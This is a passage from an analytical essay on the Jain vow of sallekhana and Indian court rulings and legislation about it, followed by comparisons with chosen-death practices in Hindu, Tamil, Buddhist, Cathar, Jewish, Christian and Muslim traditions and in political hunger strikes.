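They relied on earlier cases. In 1987 the same High Court had upheld most of a Rajasthan ordinance against sati and rejected the claim that religion protected the practice. In *Gian Kaur*, the Supreme Court had held that Article 21 contains no right to die. In *Javed*, a case about a law that barred people with more than two children from some elected offices, it had held that the constitution does not protect religious practices that are not essential to the religion.

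Ambwani then found that the vow had not been treated as essential in any scripture, sermon or article, or in the practice of Jain ascetics. He said that no text described it as the only way to reach moksha, that most ascetics had not used it, and that Jains had not practised it frequently. He set aside the argument that the fast is not suicide because it is voluntary and non-violent. Even if that were so, he wrote, it would be "another thing" to call it a protected religious practice.

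He then reasoned that the constitution grants no right to take one's own life and that Article 25 is subject to Article 21. He concluded that religious freedom cannot protect the taking of one's own life, whether the practice is "essential or non-essential or voluntary", even in extraordinary circumstances. If this is right, the long inquiry into what Jainism requires was unnecessary, because religious freedom would not have protected the practice even if every Jain scripture had commanded it.

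The court ordered the state authorities to stop the practice "in any form", to treat it as suicide under section 309, and to treat helping with it as abetment under section 306. The police had to register any complaint as a criminal case and investigate it. The order made no exception for a person in the last hours of an illness.

### How well the reasoning holds up

C. Devkumar Jain, a scientist who went through the judgment paragraph by paragraph, singled out the judges' statement that there was no evidence that Jains had practised the fast before or after the constitution came into force. Soni's own petition listed cases from 1993 to 2003, and his argument depended on Jains still practising the fast. The memorial stones at Shravanabelgola go back some 1,400 years. Devkumar Jain suggests that the judges may have made this mistake because the Jain side had disputed Soni's examples. That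 may be so, but in its reply the association accepted that the list "may be true" and added that the practice was more than 2,000 years old.

The judges also applied an unusually strict version of the essential practice test. They asked whether the vow was the only way to reach moksha, a standard hardly any custom could meet. A Jain could in principle reach moksha without ever visiting a temple, but it would be odd to conclude that temple worship is not essential to the religion of Jains who worship there. The judges might have asked instead whether Jain teachers had treated the vow as the proper end of a religious life. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, which both branches accept, includes the vow in its account of the householder's duties, and that is fairly good evidence that the teachers did.

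A larger problem is that the court's order doesn't follow from its reasons. The judges argued that the constitution does not protect the fast, then ordered the police to treat it as suicide. Article 25 doesn't protect cricket either, because no religion requires its members to play it, but cricket is legal. To make the fast a crime, the judges needed to show that it met the legal definition of suicide, which includes intention, as Soni acknowledged in his own petition. They never examined whether a Jain under the vow intends to die. They also summarised the *Shanbaug* ruling, which left open a question about refusing food, but they did not answer that question.

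The lawyer Suhrith Parthasarathy made a different criticism, arguing that sallekhana is not an attempt at an unnatural death but part of a person's ethical choice to live with dignity until the end. This is the strongest constitutional argument for the vow, because it relies on Article 21 instead of claiming that Article 25 overrides it. *Gian Kaur* supports the argument for someone who is already dying. The argument is much harder to extend to a person who might have lived for years, since the five judges wrote that Article 21 gives no right to cut short the natural span of life.

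The High Court deserves more credit than its Jain critics usually give it. It had to follow *Gian Kaur*, and under the cattle case, Article 25 did not protect optional practices. Jain texts treat the vow as voluntary, and few Jains take it. The defenders asked for immunity for everyone who took the vow and gave the judges no way to distinguish a dying patient from a healthy old woman, or a vow taken freely from one taken because the family wished it. The judges were also unwilling to distinguish cases and refused immunity altogether.

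Devkumar Jain seems to have recognised this. He urged Jain organisations to write standard procedures and safety guidelines for the vow, have them accredited, and present them to the judges and the government. He also advised the appeal lawyers to play down the claim that the petition was a Hindu attack on a minority, because Hindus have similar practices. He thought the community should examine its conscience over the publicity given to Vimla Jain's death.

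### The protests and the stay

Thousands of Jains protested across India in the following weeks, according to *Jain fasting ban suspended*, a report in Malaysia's The Star. Jain organisations appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the High Court had ruled "without appreciating the basic philosophy and tenets" of their religion (The Hindu, 2015). They hired three of the country's best-known advocates, who did not need to argue the case. Chief Justice H. L. Dattu and Justice Amitava Roy dictated an order suspending the ruling as soon as the clerk called the case, the Times of India reported.

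The Supreme Court stayed the Rajasthan High Court's decision on 31 August 2015. Some accounts give the year as 2016, but DNA's *Supreme Court stays Rajasthan High Court decision* (2015) and several other newspapers reported the order on the day it was made.

The order, known as a stay, suspends a lower court's ruling until the higher court has decided the appeal, without deciding who is right. It returned the law to its position before 10 August, when nobody had settled whether the fast was a crime and the police in Rajasthan left it alone. The judges did not declare a right to fast to death, although the Tribune wrote that they had "restored Jains' right to fast till death". They also granted leave to appeal, which means the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in full.

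Before granting a stay, judges usually compare the harm each possible mistake would do. Legally India's *SC hearing on the Jain Santhara ban* considered the stay a foregone conclusion, because Jains would have lost a religious freedom in the meantime if the Supreme Court later found the ban unlawful. Any Jain who died during the ban would have permanently lost the chance to undertake the fast. Wrongly staying the ban would also do irreversible harm, since people would go on dying by a practice that the court might later call suicide. The judges gave no reasons, but it is understandable that they preferred to leave a centuries-old custom undisturbed for a few years.

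In 2015, JURIST expected a final decision to take several years (*India top court stays order banning extreme religious fasting*). Eleven years later, in June 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that the matter was still pending.

### Parliament changes the crime of suicide

According to NDTV's *How Courts Deal With Hunger Strikes*, the Mental Healthcare Act 2017 effectively decriminalised attempted suicide, an offence under section 309 of the Penal Code. The act came into force on 29 May 2018. Under section 115, courts must presume, unless someone proves otherwise, that a person who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and must not try or punish that person under the Penal Code. The government must provide care, treatment and rehabilitation.

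Section 115 protects people whom the law presumes to be distressed, but the Jain defence of the vow rests on the calm of the person taking it. A Jain who proved that she was calm would rebut that presumption, and a prosecutor who read the section literally could argue that she had lost her immunity. Parliament probably didn't intend this. The duty to treat a person who has attempted suicide might also give a hospital grounds to intervene in a fast.

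The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the 1860 penal code on 1 July 2024, removes most of this difficulty because it has no general offence of attempting suicide. Section 226 punishes attempted suicide only when it is meant to force a public servant to act or to stop them from acting. This could apply to some political hunger strikes, but a Jain under the vow makes no demand on any official.

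Abetting a suicide is still a crime. Section 108 keeps the old maximum of ten years in prison, and section 107 allows death or life imprisonment if the person who died was a child or of unsound mind. So if the Supreme Court restored the High Court's ruling, a person who began the fast would commit no offence, but the monk who gave the vow might go to prison. England has had a similar combination since 1961, so it isn't absurd, but it makes the dispute entirely about the helpers' liability. A monk can be guilty of abetment only if the death is a suicide, and Parliament has not defined the word.

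### Feeding tubes and hunger strikes

In *Common Cause* (2018), five judges of the Supreme Court settled what *Gian Kaur* had said only "may" be the law. They recognised a right to die with dignity and permitted doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment under fixed safeguards, which the court simplified in 2023. Two medical boards of three doctors each must examine the case, as palliativecare.in's *Supreme Court's Verdict in Harish Rana v Union of India* (2026) explains.

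No court applied these rules in full until the case of Harish Rana, a student who fell from the fourth floor of his lodgings in 2013 and never regained consciousness. He breathed without a ventilator and received food and water through a tube into his stomach. The Delhi High Court refused his parents' request in 2024. According to Supreme Court Observer, a website that follows the Supreme Court's work, the High Court reasoned that Rana would starve to death without the tube, so removing it would not count as passive euthanasia.

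On 11 March 2026 the Supreme Court allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube. It held that tube feeding is medical treatment, which a medical board may stop like any other (Verdictum, 2026). The judges also asked the government to pass a law on the end of life, partly so that poverty would not shape such decisions (ThePrint, *'Worry more devastating than funeral fire'*, 2026).

The ruling helps defenders of sallekhana because India's highest court accepted that people may lawfully bring about a death by withholding food. A fast therefore cannot be unlawful merely because the person would have lived longer by eating. The ruling would clearly cover a patient like Mrs Shah, who refused intravenous feeding. However, Rana was fed as a patient, and a monk who eats from his cupped hands is not receiving medical treatment. Doctors and judges also had to decide for Rana, who could not decide for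 himself, while the vow requires a conscious person to decide.

At a hearing in January 2026, the government's lawyer proposed a test that would separate the cases differently. According to The Federal's *Passive euthanasia case*, she argued that doctors may stop treatment only if the underlying illness, rather than the lack of treatment, causes the death. Someone who takes the vow a few hours before dying of cancer would meet this test, but Shantisagara would not, because he was going blind and blindness is not fatal. Even Rana's case would be hard to fit under it, because he had survived for thirteen years with the tube.

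Indian courts have also dealt with people who refuse food for political reasons. Irom Sharmila fasted from 2000 to 2016 against a law that gives soldiers special powers. The police repeatedly arrested her under section 309 and had her fed through a tube in her nose. A court in Manipur acquitted her in 2016, ruling that a hunger strike is political dissent and not attempted suicide. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered medical care for the farmers' leader Jagjit Singh Dallewal and told the authorities not to make him end his fast unless this was necessary to save his life.

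Jain lawyers have usually distinguished sallekhana from hunger strikes, and the Jaipur association pointed out that a striker stops when the government gives in. The distinction is sound, but it may hurt their case. A striker wants to live, so a doctor who feeds him at the last moment is in a sense helping him. If judges still let him refuse food for weeks, they might respect a Jain's refusal too. But they might equally hold that the state's duty to save life applies most strongly to someone who intends to fast until death.

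That duty came before the courts again in July 2026. Delhi police had taken the activist Sonam Wangchuk to hospital by force during a hunger strike over leaked examination papers (Bakshi, 2026, *Sonam Wangchuk Protest*). A High Court judge held that this did not violate his bodily autonomy. According to NDTV, the appeal is based on the claim that Article 21 allows a competent adult to refuse medical treatment. If the claim succeeds, police will find it much harder to take a fasting Jain to hospital by force.

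### Nine judges and the essential practice test

The Supreme Court may abandon the essential religious practice test, which sallekhana failed in 2015. The test is before nine judges because of a dispute over the Sabarimala temple in Kerala, which excluded women between the ages of 10 and 50. In 2018 a five-judge bench voted four to one to end the exclusion, with the majority holding that it was not an essential religious practice. Justice Indu Malhotra dissented, warning courts against judging religious belief by its rationality, according to Outlook India's *Sabarimala Case*. More than 50 petitions asked the court to reconsider, and in 2019 it referred the underlying questions to a larger bench.

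The nine judges heard arguments for 16 days in April and May 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026) reported that the Union government's lawyer urged them to move away from the essential practice test. Other lawyers called the test "unstable" and "unworkable". On 25 November, Justice B. V. Nagarathna, a member of the bench, indicated that the judgment would probably come by 18 December, according to The New Indian Express' *Sabarimala case*. Other disputes depend on the judgment, including one over the Bohras' power to excommunicate members, which the court upheld in 1962. In Onmanorama's *Supreme Court's Sabarimala verdict due before Christmas* (2026), a lawyer listed several of these disputes and did not mention sallekhana, but the ruling would bind the judges who hear the Jain appeal.

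If the nine judges abandon the test, the High Court's finding that the vow is not essential to Jainism will no longer matter. Its broader ground, that Article 25 is subject to the right to life, could still stand. The bench has considered that question too, and The Wire's *SC reserves verdict in Sabarimala reference after 16 days of hearing* describes the article's phrase "subject to other provisions of this Part" as a key issue in the hearing.

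The phrase might mean that one person's religion cannot override another person's rights, so that a priest may not sacrifice a child even if his scripture commands it. Or it might mean, as the High Court assumed, that a person's own right to life limits what she may do to herself for religious reasons. The first reading seems more natural because rights normally protect their holder against other people, though *Gian Kaur* gives some support to the High Court's reading.

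The nine judges must also decide whether a person outside a religious group may challenge its practices through a public interest petition, according to LiveLaw's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026). The Jaipur association had objected to Soni as an outsider, calling him a "meddlesome interloper". A rule against such petitions could end his case without a ruling on the vow. If the person who died was willing and the family approved, it would also leave only the police to bring a case.

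### A petition about children

The narrowest case concerns people who cannot consent. After Viyana Jain's death became known in May 2025, the activist Pranshu Jain asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to ban the vow for minors and "persons of unsound mind", according to The Week's *Impose ban on 'Santhara' vow for minors 'persons of unsound mind'* (2025). In June the judges had Viyana's parents added to the case, without commenting on its merits. In July they sent a notice to the National Human Rights Commission and expected to hold the next hearing on 25 August 2025, The Week reported.

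This petition avoids almost every difficulty in Soni's, because a judge could grant it without deciding whether the vow is suicide or doubting that an adult may take it. Jain doctrine also supports it, since Pujyapada required a willing person. Criminal law would be less suitable. Section 107 of the new code punishes people who abet a child's suicide, but Viyana died of her tumour, and a three-year-old who repeats or hears a vow has not killed herself. A judge who wanted to protect children would do better to ask whether Viyana was receiving proper medical care.

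### What the Supreme Court would have to decide

The Supreme Court could avoid most of the dispute by finding that Soni had no right to bring the petition, or that the repeal of section 309 had left too little to decide. Jains would then be free of the 2015 order, but their monks would still not know whether section 108 applied to them.

If the judges do reach the vow itself, they will have to decide whether a person who stops eating, knowing that death will follow, commits suicide, a question *Shanbaug* left open. Under Katju's definition the answer is always yes. If intention decides it, a court would need evidence of what each person wanted, which would be harder to establish than usual because the main witness would be dead.

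They would also have to say how close to death a person must be before *Gian Kaur*'s passage about dignity applies. Two medical boards considered Rana's case. No one proposed anything similar to the High Court in Jaipur, and Samantabhadra's verse, at least in Tukol's translation, accepts old age alone as grounds for the fast. Requiring a terminal illness would protect people who take the vow on their deathbeds but not people like Kela Devi.

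For everyone that line excludes, the judges would still need to decide whether Article 25's guarantee of religious freedom protects a vow that Jains honour but few of them take, and whether a person's own right to life can be a reason to forbid it.

The law of abetment would have to distinguish a nun who sits with a dying woman and recites prayers from a monk who suggests the vow to a frightened family. The court could also set conditions, as it did for the withdrawal of treatment, such as a minimum age, a doctor's opinion, and a private conversation between the person and someone who is neither a relative nor a Jain teacher. Neither Soni nor the Jain organisations asked the High Court for rules of this kind.

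## Which other religious practices involve a chosen death?

Hindus, Buddhists, Jews, Christians and Muslims have all honoured some deaths that a person could have avoided. The reasons for such deaths differ. A few people may want death itself. Others want something they think only death can bring, like a poet who fasts to rejoin a dead friend. Others accept death in pursuit of another goal, like a firefighter who goes back into a burning house for a child but would much rather survive. And some threaten to die to get something from people who want them alive.

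One test is whether the person would choose to live if he could get what he wanted without dying. The firefighter and the person making a threat would, and so would the poet if his friend came back. Only someone who wanted death for its own sake would refuse.

### Hindu fasts and the renouncer's death

The Hindu practice closest to sallekhana is prayopavesa, which means sitting down to await death while fasting. Modern teachers allow it only to a person who has no ambitions or responsibilities left, or who has a terminal disease or a severe disability. He must announce the decision well in advance and fast under community supervision. One of the older grounds is that he can no longer perform the usual rites of bodily purification, which resembles Shantisagara's complaint that he could not walk without breaking his vows.

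Sivaya Subramuniyaswami, an American who founded a Hindu monastery in Hawaii, set out conditions of this kind in his catechism *Dancing with Siva*. In 2001 doctors told him that he had terminal intestinal cancer, and he fasted until he died that November. Vinoba Bhave, a land reformer and follower of Gandhi, also fasted to death, in 1982, aged 87. Some writers call Bhave's death santhara, so the Hindu and Jain fasts are hard to tell apart when the person is old and ill.

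The Sanskrit epics use the idea much more loosely. In the *Mahabharata*, Prince Duryodhana resolves to fast to death out of humiliation, because the cousins he hates have rescued him from captivity. Demons who need him for a coming war talk him out of it. In the *Ramayana*, a search party of monkeys fails to find the kidnapped Sita and would rather fast to death than face their king. They carry on after a vulture overhears them and tells them where she is. These characters act from shame and fear, and they want to live as soon as their problem goes away. The strict conditions therefore seem to be a teacher's ideal rather than a description of everything the word once covered.

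King Parikshit, in the *Bhagavata Purana*, fits the ideal better. A curse has condemned him to die within days, so he hands over his kingdom and fasts by the Ganges while a sage recites scripture to him. His fast doesn't cause his death, and he wants to spend his last days hearing the recitation.

Hindu renouncers (*sannyasis*) give up home, property and the household's ritual fires. Their heirs treat them as dead, and when they die their followers usually bury them, because a renouncer no longer has the fires for a cremation. The *Jabala Upanishad*, one of the oldest of about twenty surviving Sanskrit texts on renunciation (the Sannyasa Upanishads), lists several ways in which a wandering ascetic may end his life, including fasting and a "great journey" from which he does not return. The text also allows a gravely ill person to renounce in thought or speech alone, much as a dying Jain layperson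 takes on a monk's vows.

Most renouncers, however, were supposed to wait. Under the law code of Manu, a renouncer should welcome neither death nor life, but wait for his time as a servant waits for his wages. The *Acaranga Sutra* has almost the same rule, but for a monk who is fasting to death. Later Hindu jurists put the great journey on a list of customs unfit for the present age. Many Hindu teachers also believe that a person can be liberated while still alive, which would mean that liberation doesn't depend on death. The *Jabala Upanishad* is good evidence that some teachers approved of a chosen death, but it doesn't show how many renouncers chose one.

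### Facing north in Tamil poetry

The Tamil custom of *vatakkiruttal*, or sitting facing north, was also a fast until death, but people undertook it for honour or friendship. Most of the evidence comes from the *Purananuru*, an anthology of 400 poems about war and kings from the Sangam age, roughly 300 BCE to 300 CE. King Peruncheralatan fasted to death because he was ashamed of a wound in his back, which made it look as if he had been running away.

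King Kopperuncholan fasted to death after a quarrel with his sons. He had been ready to fight them until a poet asked him who would inherit the kingdom if he won. Pisirantaiyar, a poet from another kingdom who had admired the king for years without meeting him, came to die beside him. A third poet, Pottiyar, wanted to join them, but the king told him to wait until his wife had given birth. The king's refusal resembles that of Samantabhadra's teacher, since both men thought someone with work left to do should live.

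Kapilar was a poet whose friend and patron Pari had died in battle. He found a home for Pari's daughters before he fasted, and in one poem he asks fate to let the two friends be together in the next birth as in this one. For Kapilar, death was a means to that reunion. Peruncheralatan's case is similar, since he did not object to living until his life became shameful, and he would presumably have gone on ruling if he could have undone the wound.

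Few people who chose these deaths admitted to as much doubt about what would follow as Kopperuncholan did. In a poem attributed to him, he argues that people who do good may enjoy a reward in another world. If there is no such reward, they may escape rebirth, and if there is no rebirth either, they will at least leave fame as high as a Himalayan peak.

The poems are short and allusive, and much of what we know about these deaths comes from notes that later editors added, naming the poet and occasion of each poem. Jain monks already lived in the Tamil country, so they may have influenced the custom, but a Jain teacher would not have accepted shame after a battle as a reason to fast.

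### The preserved monks of Mount Yudono

Several temples in Yamagata, in northern Japan, display the seated, robed body of a monk whom believers call a *sokushinbutsu*, a buddha in this very body. Fewer than two dozen of these bodies survive, most of them from ascetics who lived near Mount Yudono between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They practised austerities for years in the hope that their bodies would not decay. Other Buddhist countries also keep the bodies of revered monks, but most of those monks died of natural causes.

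Believers hold that the Yudono monks have not died but are in deep meditation, helping the living and waiting for Maitreya, the next buddha. The monks belonged to the Shingon school of Buddhism, which teaches that a person can become a buddha in his present life, so they didn't need to die to become buddhas. They also seem to have wanted to remain in the world, in a body that others could visit. Their aim was a kind of survival, though an outsider would say that they starved themselves.

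The legends about self-mummified monks are less reliable than the physical evidence. Temples have told pilgrims that Kukai, the ninth-century founder of Shingon, brought the practice from China and still sits in meditation on Mount Koya, but an early court chronicle suggests that his followers cremated him. Japanese scholars who examined the Yudono tradition in the twentieth century found very little evidence for its most dramatic claim, that monks entered their graves alive. They also found that disciples had treated at least one of the bodies after death. The temples had a reason to promote the legends, since preserved monks attract pilgrims.

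### The Cathar endura

The Cathars were Christians in southern France and northern Italy between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries. According to the Catholic writers who condemned them, they believed that a good God made the spirit and an evil one made the material world, including the body. Their only sacrament, the *consolamentum*, absolved a person of sin and conferred the Holy Spirit. Anyone who received it became one of the "perfect", who abstained from sex, meat, eggs and cheese. Most believers therefore put off the sacrament until they were dying.

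A Cathar believer who received the sacrament and then recovered might break the rules and lose its benefit, so some refused food afterwards, a fast called the *endura*. It resembles the form of sallekhana in which a layperson takes on a monk's vows in the last days of life. But a Jain fasts to wear away karma, whereas the Cathar's sins were already forgiven, and the fast only guarded against new ones by bringing death before a lapse. A believer who could be sure of keeping the rules had no need to die, and healthy perfects lived under them for years. A surviving Cathar service book also provides for a sick person who recovers after the sacrament.

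Historians doubt that the endura was ever common. Most of the known cases date from the first years of the fourteenth century, when Peire Autier and a few other preachers were trying to revive a church that persecution had almost destroyed. With so few perfects left, all of them in hiding, a believer who recovered and lapsed might never find anyone to give the sacrament again. That would explain why people fasted then and why there is so little evidence of the practice from earlier.

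The evidence also comes almost entirely from inquisitors. R. I. Moore and some other historians argue that churchmen largely imagined the organised Cathar church they claimed to be fighting. If these historians are right, the endura may not have been an established rite. Still, some of the testimony is too awkward and specific to look invented. Sybille Pierre told the inquisitor Jacques Fournier, later Pope Benedict XII, that a perfect had given the sacrament to her sick baby and forbidden her to feed the child any more milk. After the men left, she nursed her daughter, which angered her husband. In both this case and Viyana Jain's, adults took a vow on behalf of a child who could not understand it, though Viyana's parents did not withhold food from her.

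### Offering the body in Buddhism

Chinese Buddhists used the phrase "abandoning the body" for giving one's own body as an offering. *Burning for the Buddha* (Benn, 2007) is the first book-length study of this practice. In English it is called self-immolation, though it did not always involve fire. According to *The Bodhisattva and Those Who Burned*, an essay that draws on Benn's research, it could also include starvation.

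The scriptural model is Medicine King, a bodhisattva in the *Lotus Sutra* who burned his body in homage to a buddha. A bodhisattva is someone on the way to becoming a buddha who works for the good of others. Medicine King is reborn in the same buddha's land and goes on serving him. He could not have made his gift and lived, because dying was the gift. But he wanted to honour the buddha, and Buddhists have many ways of doing that without dying.

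Benn relies on biographies that Buddhists wrote in praise of the dead, which are better evidence of what readers admired than of what the dead had been thinking. According to the essay, the biographers praised those who acted with good intentions. Other Buddhists objected, including Yijing, a Chinese monk who had studied in India. He condemned self-immolation in the late seventh century because the monastic code forbids monks to kill themselves. Yongming Yanshou, a tenth-century monk, defended it, and in a chapter on him Benn asks whether it is a "good practice".

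Some modern Buddhists have burned themselves in protest. The monk Thich Quang Duc did so in Saigon in 1963, over the South Vietnamese government's treatment of Buddhists. In a letter to Martin Luther King two years later, another Vietnamese monk, Thich Nhat Hanh, denied that people who did this had lost hope or wished not to exist. He thought they were trying to show how much their cause mattered. Tibetans began similar protests in 2009, starting with young monks of Kirti monastery. *The Sociopolitical Lives of Dead Bodies*, an article on the Tibetan protests, describes self-immolation as almost unprecedented in Tibet until then.

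These protesters chose death as a means, expecting it to convey their message. If Thich Nhat Hanh was right about them, they would have lived had the government given way beforehand. Unlike a hunger striker, though, a person who dies at once gives the government no chance to save him by conceding.

### Dying sooner than break a commandment

Martyrs are usually killed by others. They choose to refuse the act that would save them, and death is a consequence of that refusal. All three religions that honour martyrs have set limits on when a believer should accept death.

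Leviticus speaks of commandments that a person shall "live by", and the rabbis of the Talmud took this to mean that he should not die by them. A Jew threatened with death may therefore break almost any commandment. He must accept death rather than commit idolatry, murder or certain sexual offences, and this duty is wider in public and in times of persecution. In the twelfth century, Maimonides held that a Jew who lets himself be killed when the law allowed him to give way is guilty of his own death.

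Christians had to decide what to think of people who volunteered for martyrdom. According to the *Martyrdom of Polycarp*, a second-century account of a bishop's execution, a man called Quintus gave himself up to the Romans and persuaded others to do so. When he saw the wild animals, he lost his nerve and sacrificed to the emperor's gods. The writer concludes that Christians should not hand themselves over. Polycarp himself withdrew to the countryside, and when soldiers caught him, he refused to curse Christ.

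The Qur'an allows a believer to deny the faith under compulsion if his heart stays firm. Muslims connect the verse with Ammar ibn Yasir, a companion of Muhammad who gave in under torture. Muhammad told him to do the same if it happened again. Ammar's parents had refused and died, and Muslims honour them as among the first martyrs. Jurists generally concluded that denying the faith under compulsion was permitted but refusing was better. Islam also honours those who die fighting in God's cause. But a fighter hopes to win, and according to a well-known saying of Muhammad, Muslims should not wish to meet the enemy.

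Some martyrs welcomed death. Ignatius of Antioch, on his way to execution in Rome in the early second century, wrote to beg the Christians there not to rescue him. In the Talmud, Rabbi Akiva says as the Romans execute him that he has always wondered whether he would get the chance to fulfil the command to love God "with all your soul". Ignatius would probably have refused an offer of release, whereas Akiva had not sought death but valued it as a chance to obey.

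We know of most of these martyrs through their admirers. Candida Moss, a historian of early Christianity, argues that Christian writers greatly exaggerated how often the Romans persecuted Christians. The rules limiting martyrdom are better evidence than the stories, because rabbis and jurists had no reason to write them unless some believers were too eager for it. The rules also resemble the Jain teaching about the sick monk, who would also prefer to live but will not ask for help even if he dies without it.

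### Gandhi's two kinds of fast

Indians used fasts to put pressure on one another long before Gandhi. In the *Ramayana*, Bharata threatens to lie without food at the door of his exiled brother Rama until Rama agrees to come home and take the throne. Rama tells him that a warrior should not behave this way.

A hunger striker wants to live and have the demand met. His threat works only if the authorities want him alive and believe that he might die, so he has to accept a real risk of death. The Indian Express' *Before Sonam Wangchuk, a look at India's iconic fasts* lists several strikers who did die. Jatin Das died in Lahore jail in 1929 while he and other revolutionaries were demanding treatment as political prisoners. Potti Sriramulu fasted in 1952 for a separate state for Telugu speakers. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru could have saved him by acting a few days sooner. Nehru wrote on 12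 December that it was time to accept the demand, but Sriramulu died on the 15th, and Nehru announced the new state two days later, after riots.

Gandhi's fast in September 1932 was a threat of this kind. The British had granted separate electorates to the so-called Depressed Classes, the castes whom other Hindus treated as untouchable. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, wanted separate electorates because he thought higher-caste voters would otherwise decide who represented the Depressed Classes. Gandhi believed separate electorates would permanently divide Hindus, and he fasted in prison until Ambedkar and the other leaders agreed, within six days, to joint electorates with more reserved seats. The fast had forced Ambedkar to choose between an arrangement he thought his people needed and responsibility for Gandhi's death, and he later condemned it bitterly.

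In May 1933 Gandhi fasted again. According to Hindustan Times' *Taste of Life*, he wrote from prison that this time he was fasting for self-purification, not to force the government or orthodox Hindus to do anything. When he ended the fast, he said he had not acted "from any desire to exert pressure upon the government or my friends". He had fixed its length in advance, so nobody could shorten it by giving in. He expected to survive the fast but accepted that he might die, writing that God might will him to "perish in the effort".

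The distinction is real, but the fast still put pressure on people. Gandhi had warned Hindus after the 1932 agreement that he would fast again if they neglected the campaign against untouchability, and he described the new fast as an appeal to the hearts of caste Hindus. The government released him on the first day because it feared he would die in custody. Nehru, also in prison, wrote angrily in his diary and wondered what would become of the national movement if Gandhi starved himself over a religious dispute. Gandhi could reply that he foresaw the pressure but did not intend it. Defenders of sallekhana similarly argue that the person fasting foresees death but does not intend it.

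Gandhi also warned others not to fast "mechanically in imitation" of him. He thought a fast without a pure heart and an inner call was only physical torture. Jain teachers had similar reasons for insisting on preparation and a guru's consent, though Gandhi obeyed only a voice he took to be God's.

### Sonam Wangchuk's strike

Sonam Wangchuk, the 59-year-old activist from Ladakh whom Delhi police took to hospital by force, began his hunger strike on 28 June 2026. According to The Indian Express, it was part of a protest by a group called the Cockroach Janta Party, which wanted examination reforms and the education minister's resignation. Prokerala's *Sonam Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (2026) instead gives the cause as autonomy for Ladakh, probably through confusion with his 2024 fast over Ladakh's status.

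In a video recorded in hospital, Wangchuk said he wanted to get back to his work. He asked the government to promise not to use force against the students or charge them, according to ETV Bharat's *Sonam Wangchuk Ends 26-Day Hunger Strike* (2026). He would eat the same day if it agreed, but would otherwise be "forced to continue". He ended the strike on 23 July in the presence of two ministers, after 65 members of parliament had urged him to stop. He said he did so after long negotiations and because he feared violence. The wider protest continued, according to Mid-Day's *Sonam Wangchuk ends 26-day fast following Centre's assurance* (2026).

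He finally asked for a promise much smaller than his original demands. He evidently preferred a modest concession and his life to holding out for everything he had demanded. A Jain under the final vow cannot make such a bargain, because nobody can offer anything that would end the fast.

### A Jain monk's threat to take the vow

Gunadharanandi, a Digambara teacher in the southern state of Karnataka, has threatened to take the vow of sallekhana to press the state government to set up a board for the welfare of poor Jains. In the earliest report of his threat, from March 2025, The Hans India's *Jain Seer Warns of Sallekhana Vow* reported that he and other Jains would take the vow outside the state legislature in Bengaluru "as a mark of protest" if the government did not act.

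On 27 October 2026 he gave the government ten days to set up a Jain corporation board, according to ETV Bharat's Kannada report *ಜೈನ್ ನಿಗಮ ಮಂಡಳಿ ಸ್ಥಾಪನೆಗೆ 10 ದಿನಗಳ ಗಡುವು* (2026). He planned marches in November and said he had decided to accept the vow in December. His other demands included protection for Jain monks and an end to encroachment on Jain holy places. The Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026) described the plan as a protest fast until death and did not mention sallekhana. On 28 October, ETV Bharat reported, leaders of the ruling Congress party visited him, called his demands just and asked him to give up the idea.

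On 13 November he announced that he would walk from Chikkodi to the state government's building in Belagavi, starting on 4 December. He would protest there and, if the government still refused, give up his body, according to ETV Bharat. The Kannada service of Asianet News (2026) reported that he again called this the vow of sallekhana. He complained that ministers had phoned him with promises after an earlier threat and then done nothing.

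On 4 December, the day the march was due to begin, Chief Minister D. K. Shivakumar appeared beside Gunadharanandi at a religious ceremony in Belagavi. Shivakumar promised to announce the board and its funding in the next state budget and said there was no need for a protest, ETV Bharat reported. It is unclear whether Gunadharanandi formally withdrew the threat, but he praised the chief minister there.

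The plan breaks nearly every condition of the vow. Gunadharanandi expected to walk to Belagavi in three days, so his body was not failing. The reports mention no illness and no teacher's permission, whereas Shrutasagara had his mentors' blessing, according to The Free Press Journal's *From Engineer To Ascetic* (2026). Gunadharanandi was also still pursuing a quarrel and a worldly goal. Above all, he would have dropped the plan if the government had agreed.

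Gunadharanandi could point to the story in the *Bhagavati-Aradhana* of the teacher who died to protect his community from blame for a king's murder. Like the teacher, he was acting for other Jains, many of them poor. But the teacher did not use his death to bargain with anyone. The story also excuses the teacher's death as a response to immediate danger, whereas Gunadharanandi had been making his threat for more than a year and a half.

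His protest could also harm the Jains' case in court, because their lawyers have relied on the difference between the vow and a hunger strike. He made a demand of officials, so a prosecutor could argue that section 226 of the new criminal code applies to him, though it does not apply to the ordinary vow. IBC World News' *Jain seer's Sallekhana protest over board* reported that his announcement had worried followers and other Jains.

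### The practices compared

The table gives the typical case of each practice. The third column shows whether the person would choose to live if he could get what he wanted without dying.

| Practice | What the person aims at | Would he choose to live if the aim could be met alive? | What believers expect to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sallekhana | Less karma, and vows kept to the end | Yes, until he takes the final vow, which binds him even if he recovers | The soul, in a new body or liberated |
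| Prayopavesa | A composed death once his duties are done | Unclear, since he has little left to live for; the characters in the epics would | The self, reborn or released |
| Renouncer's chosen death | Liberation | Usually yes, and most renouncers wait | The self, released from rebirth |
| Facing north | Honour, or reunion with a friend | Probably, if he could recover either | Fame, and perhaps another birth |
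| Sokushinbutsu | Buddhahood in a lasting body | Yes, and believers say that he is alive | The monk himself, in meditation |
| Endura | Staying pure after the sacrament | In principle yes, if he could be sure of not lapsing | The spirit, free of the material world |
| Buddhist offering of the body | Honouring the Buddha | Not if he wants to give his life itself; other offerings are possible | A further rebirth, without a permanent soul |
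| Self-immolation as protest | Attention to a cause | Probably, if the government gave way first | A further rebirth, and the cause |
| Martyrdom | Obedience to God | Usually yes, though Ignatius probably would not | The soul, and the body at the resurrection |
| Gandhi's fast of 1933 | Self-purification | Yes, and he set a date for eating again | The soul |
| Hunger strike | A concession from someone else | Yes | The cause; the striker need not believe in an afterlife |
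| Gunadharanandi's plan | A welfare board for Jains | Yes, by his own terms | The soul, as in sallekhana |

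## Why is survival expected to serve almost any goal?

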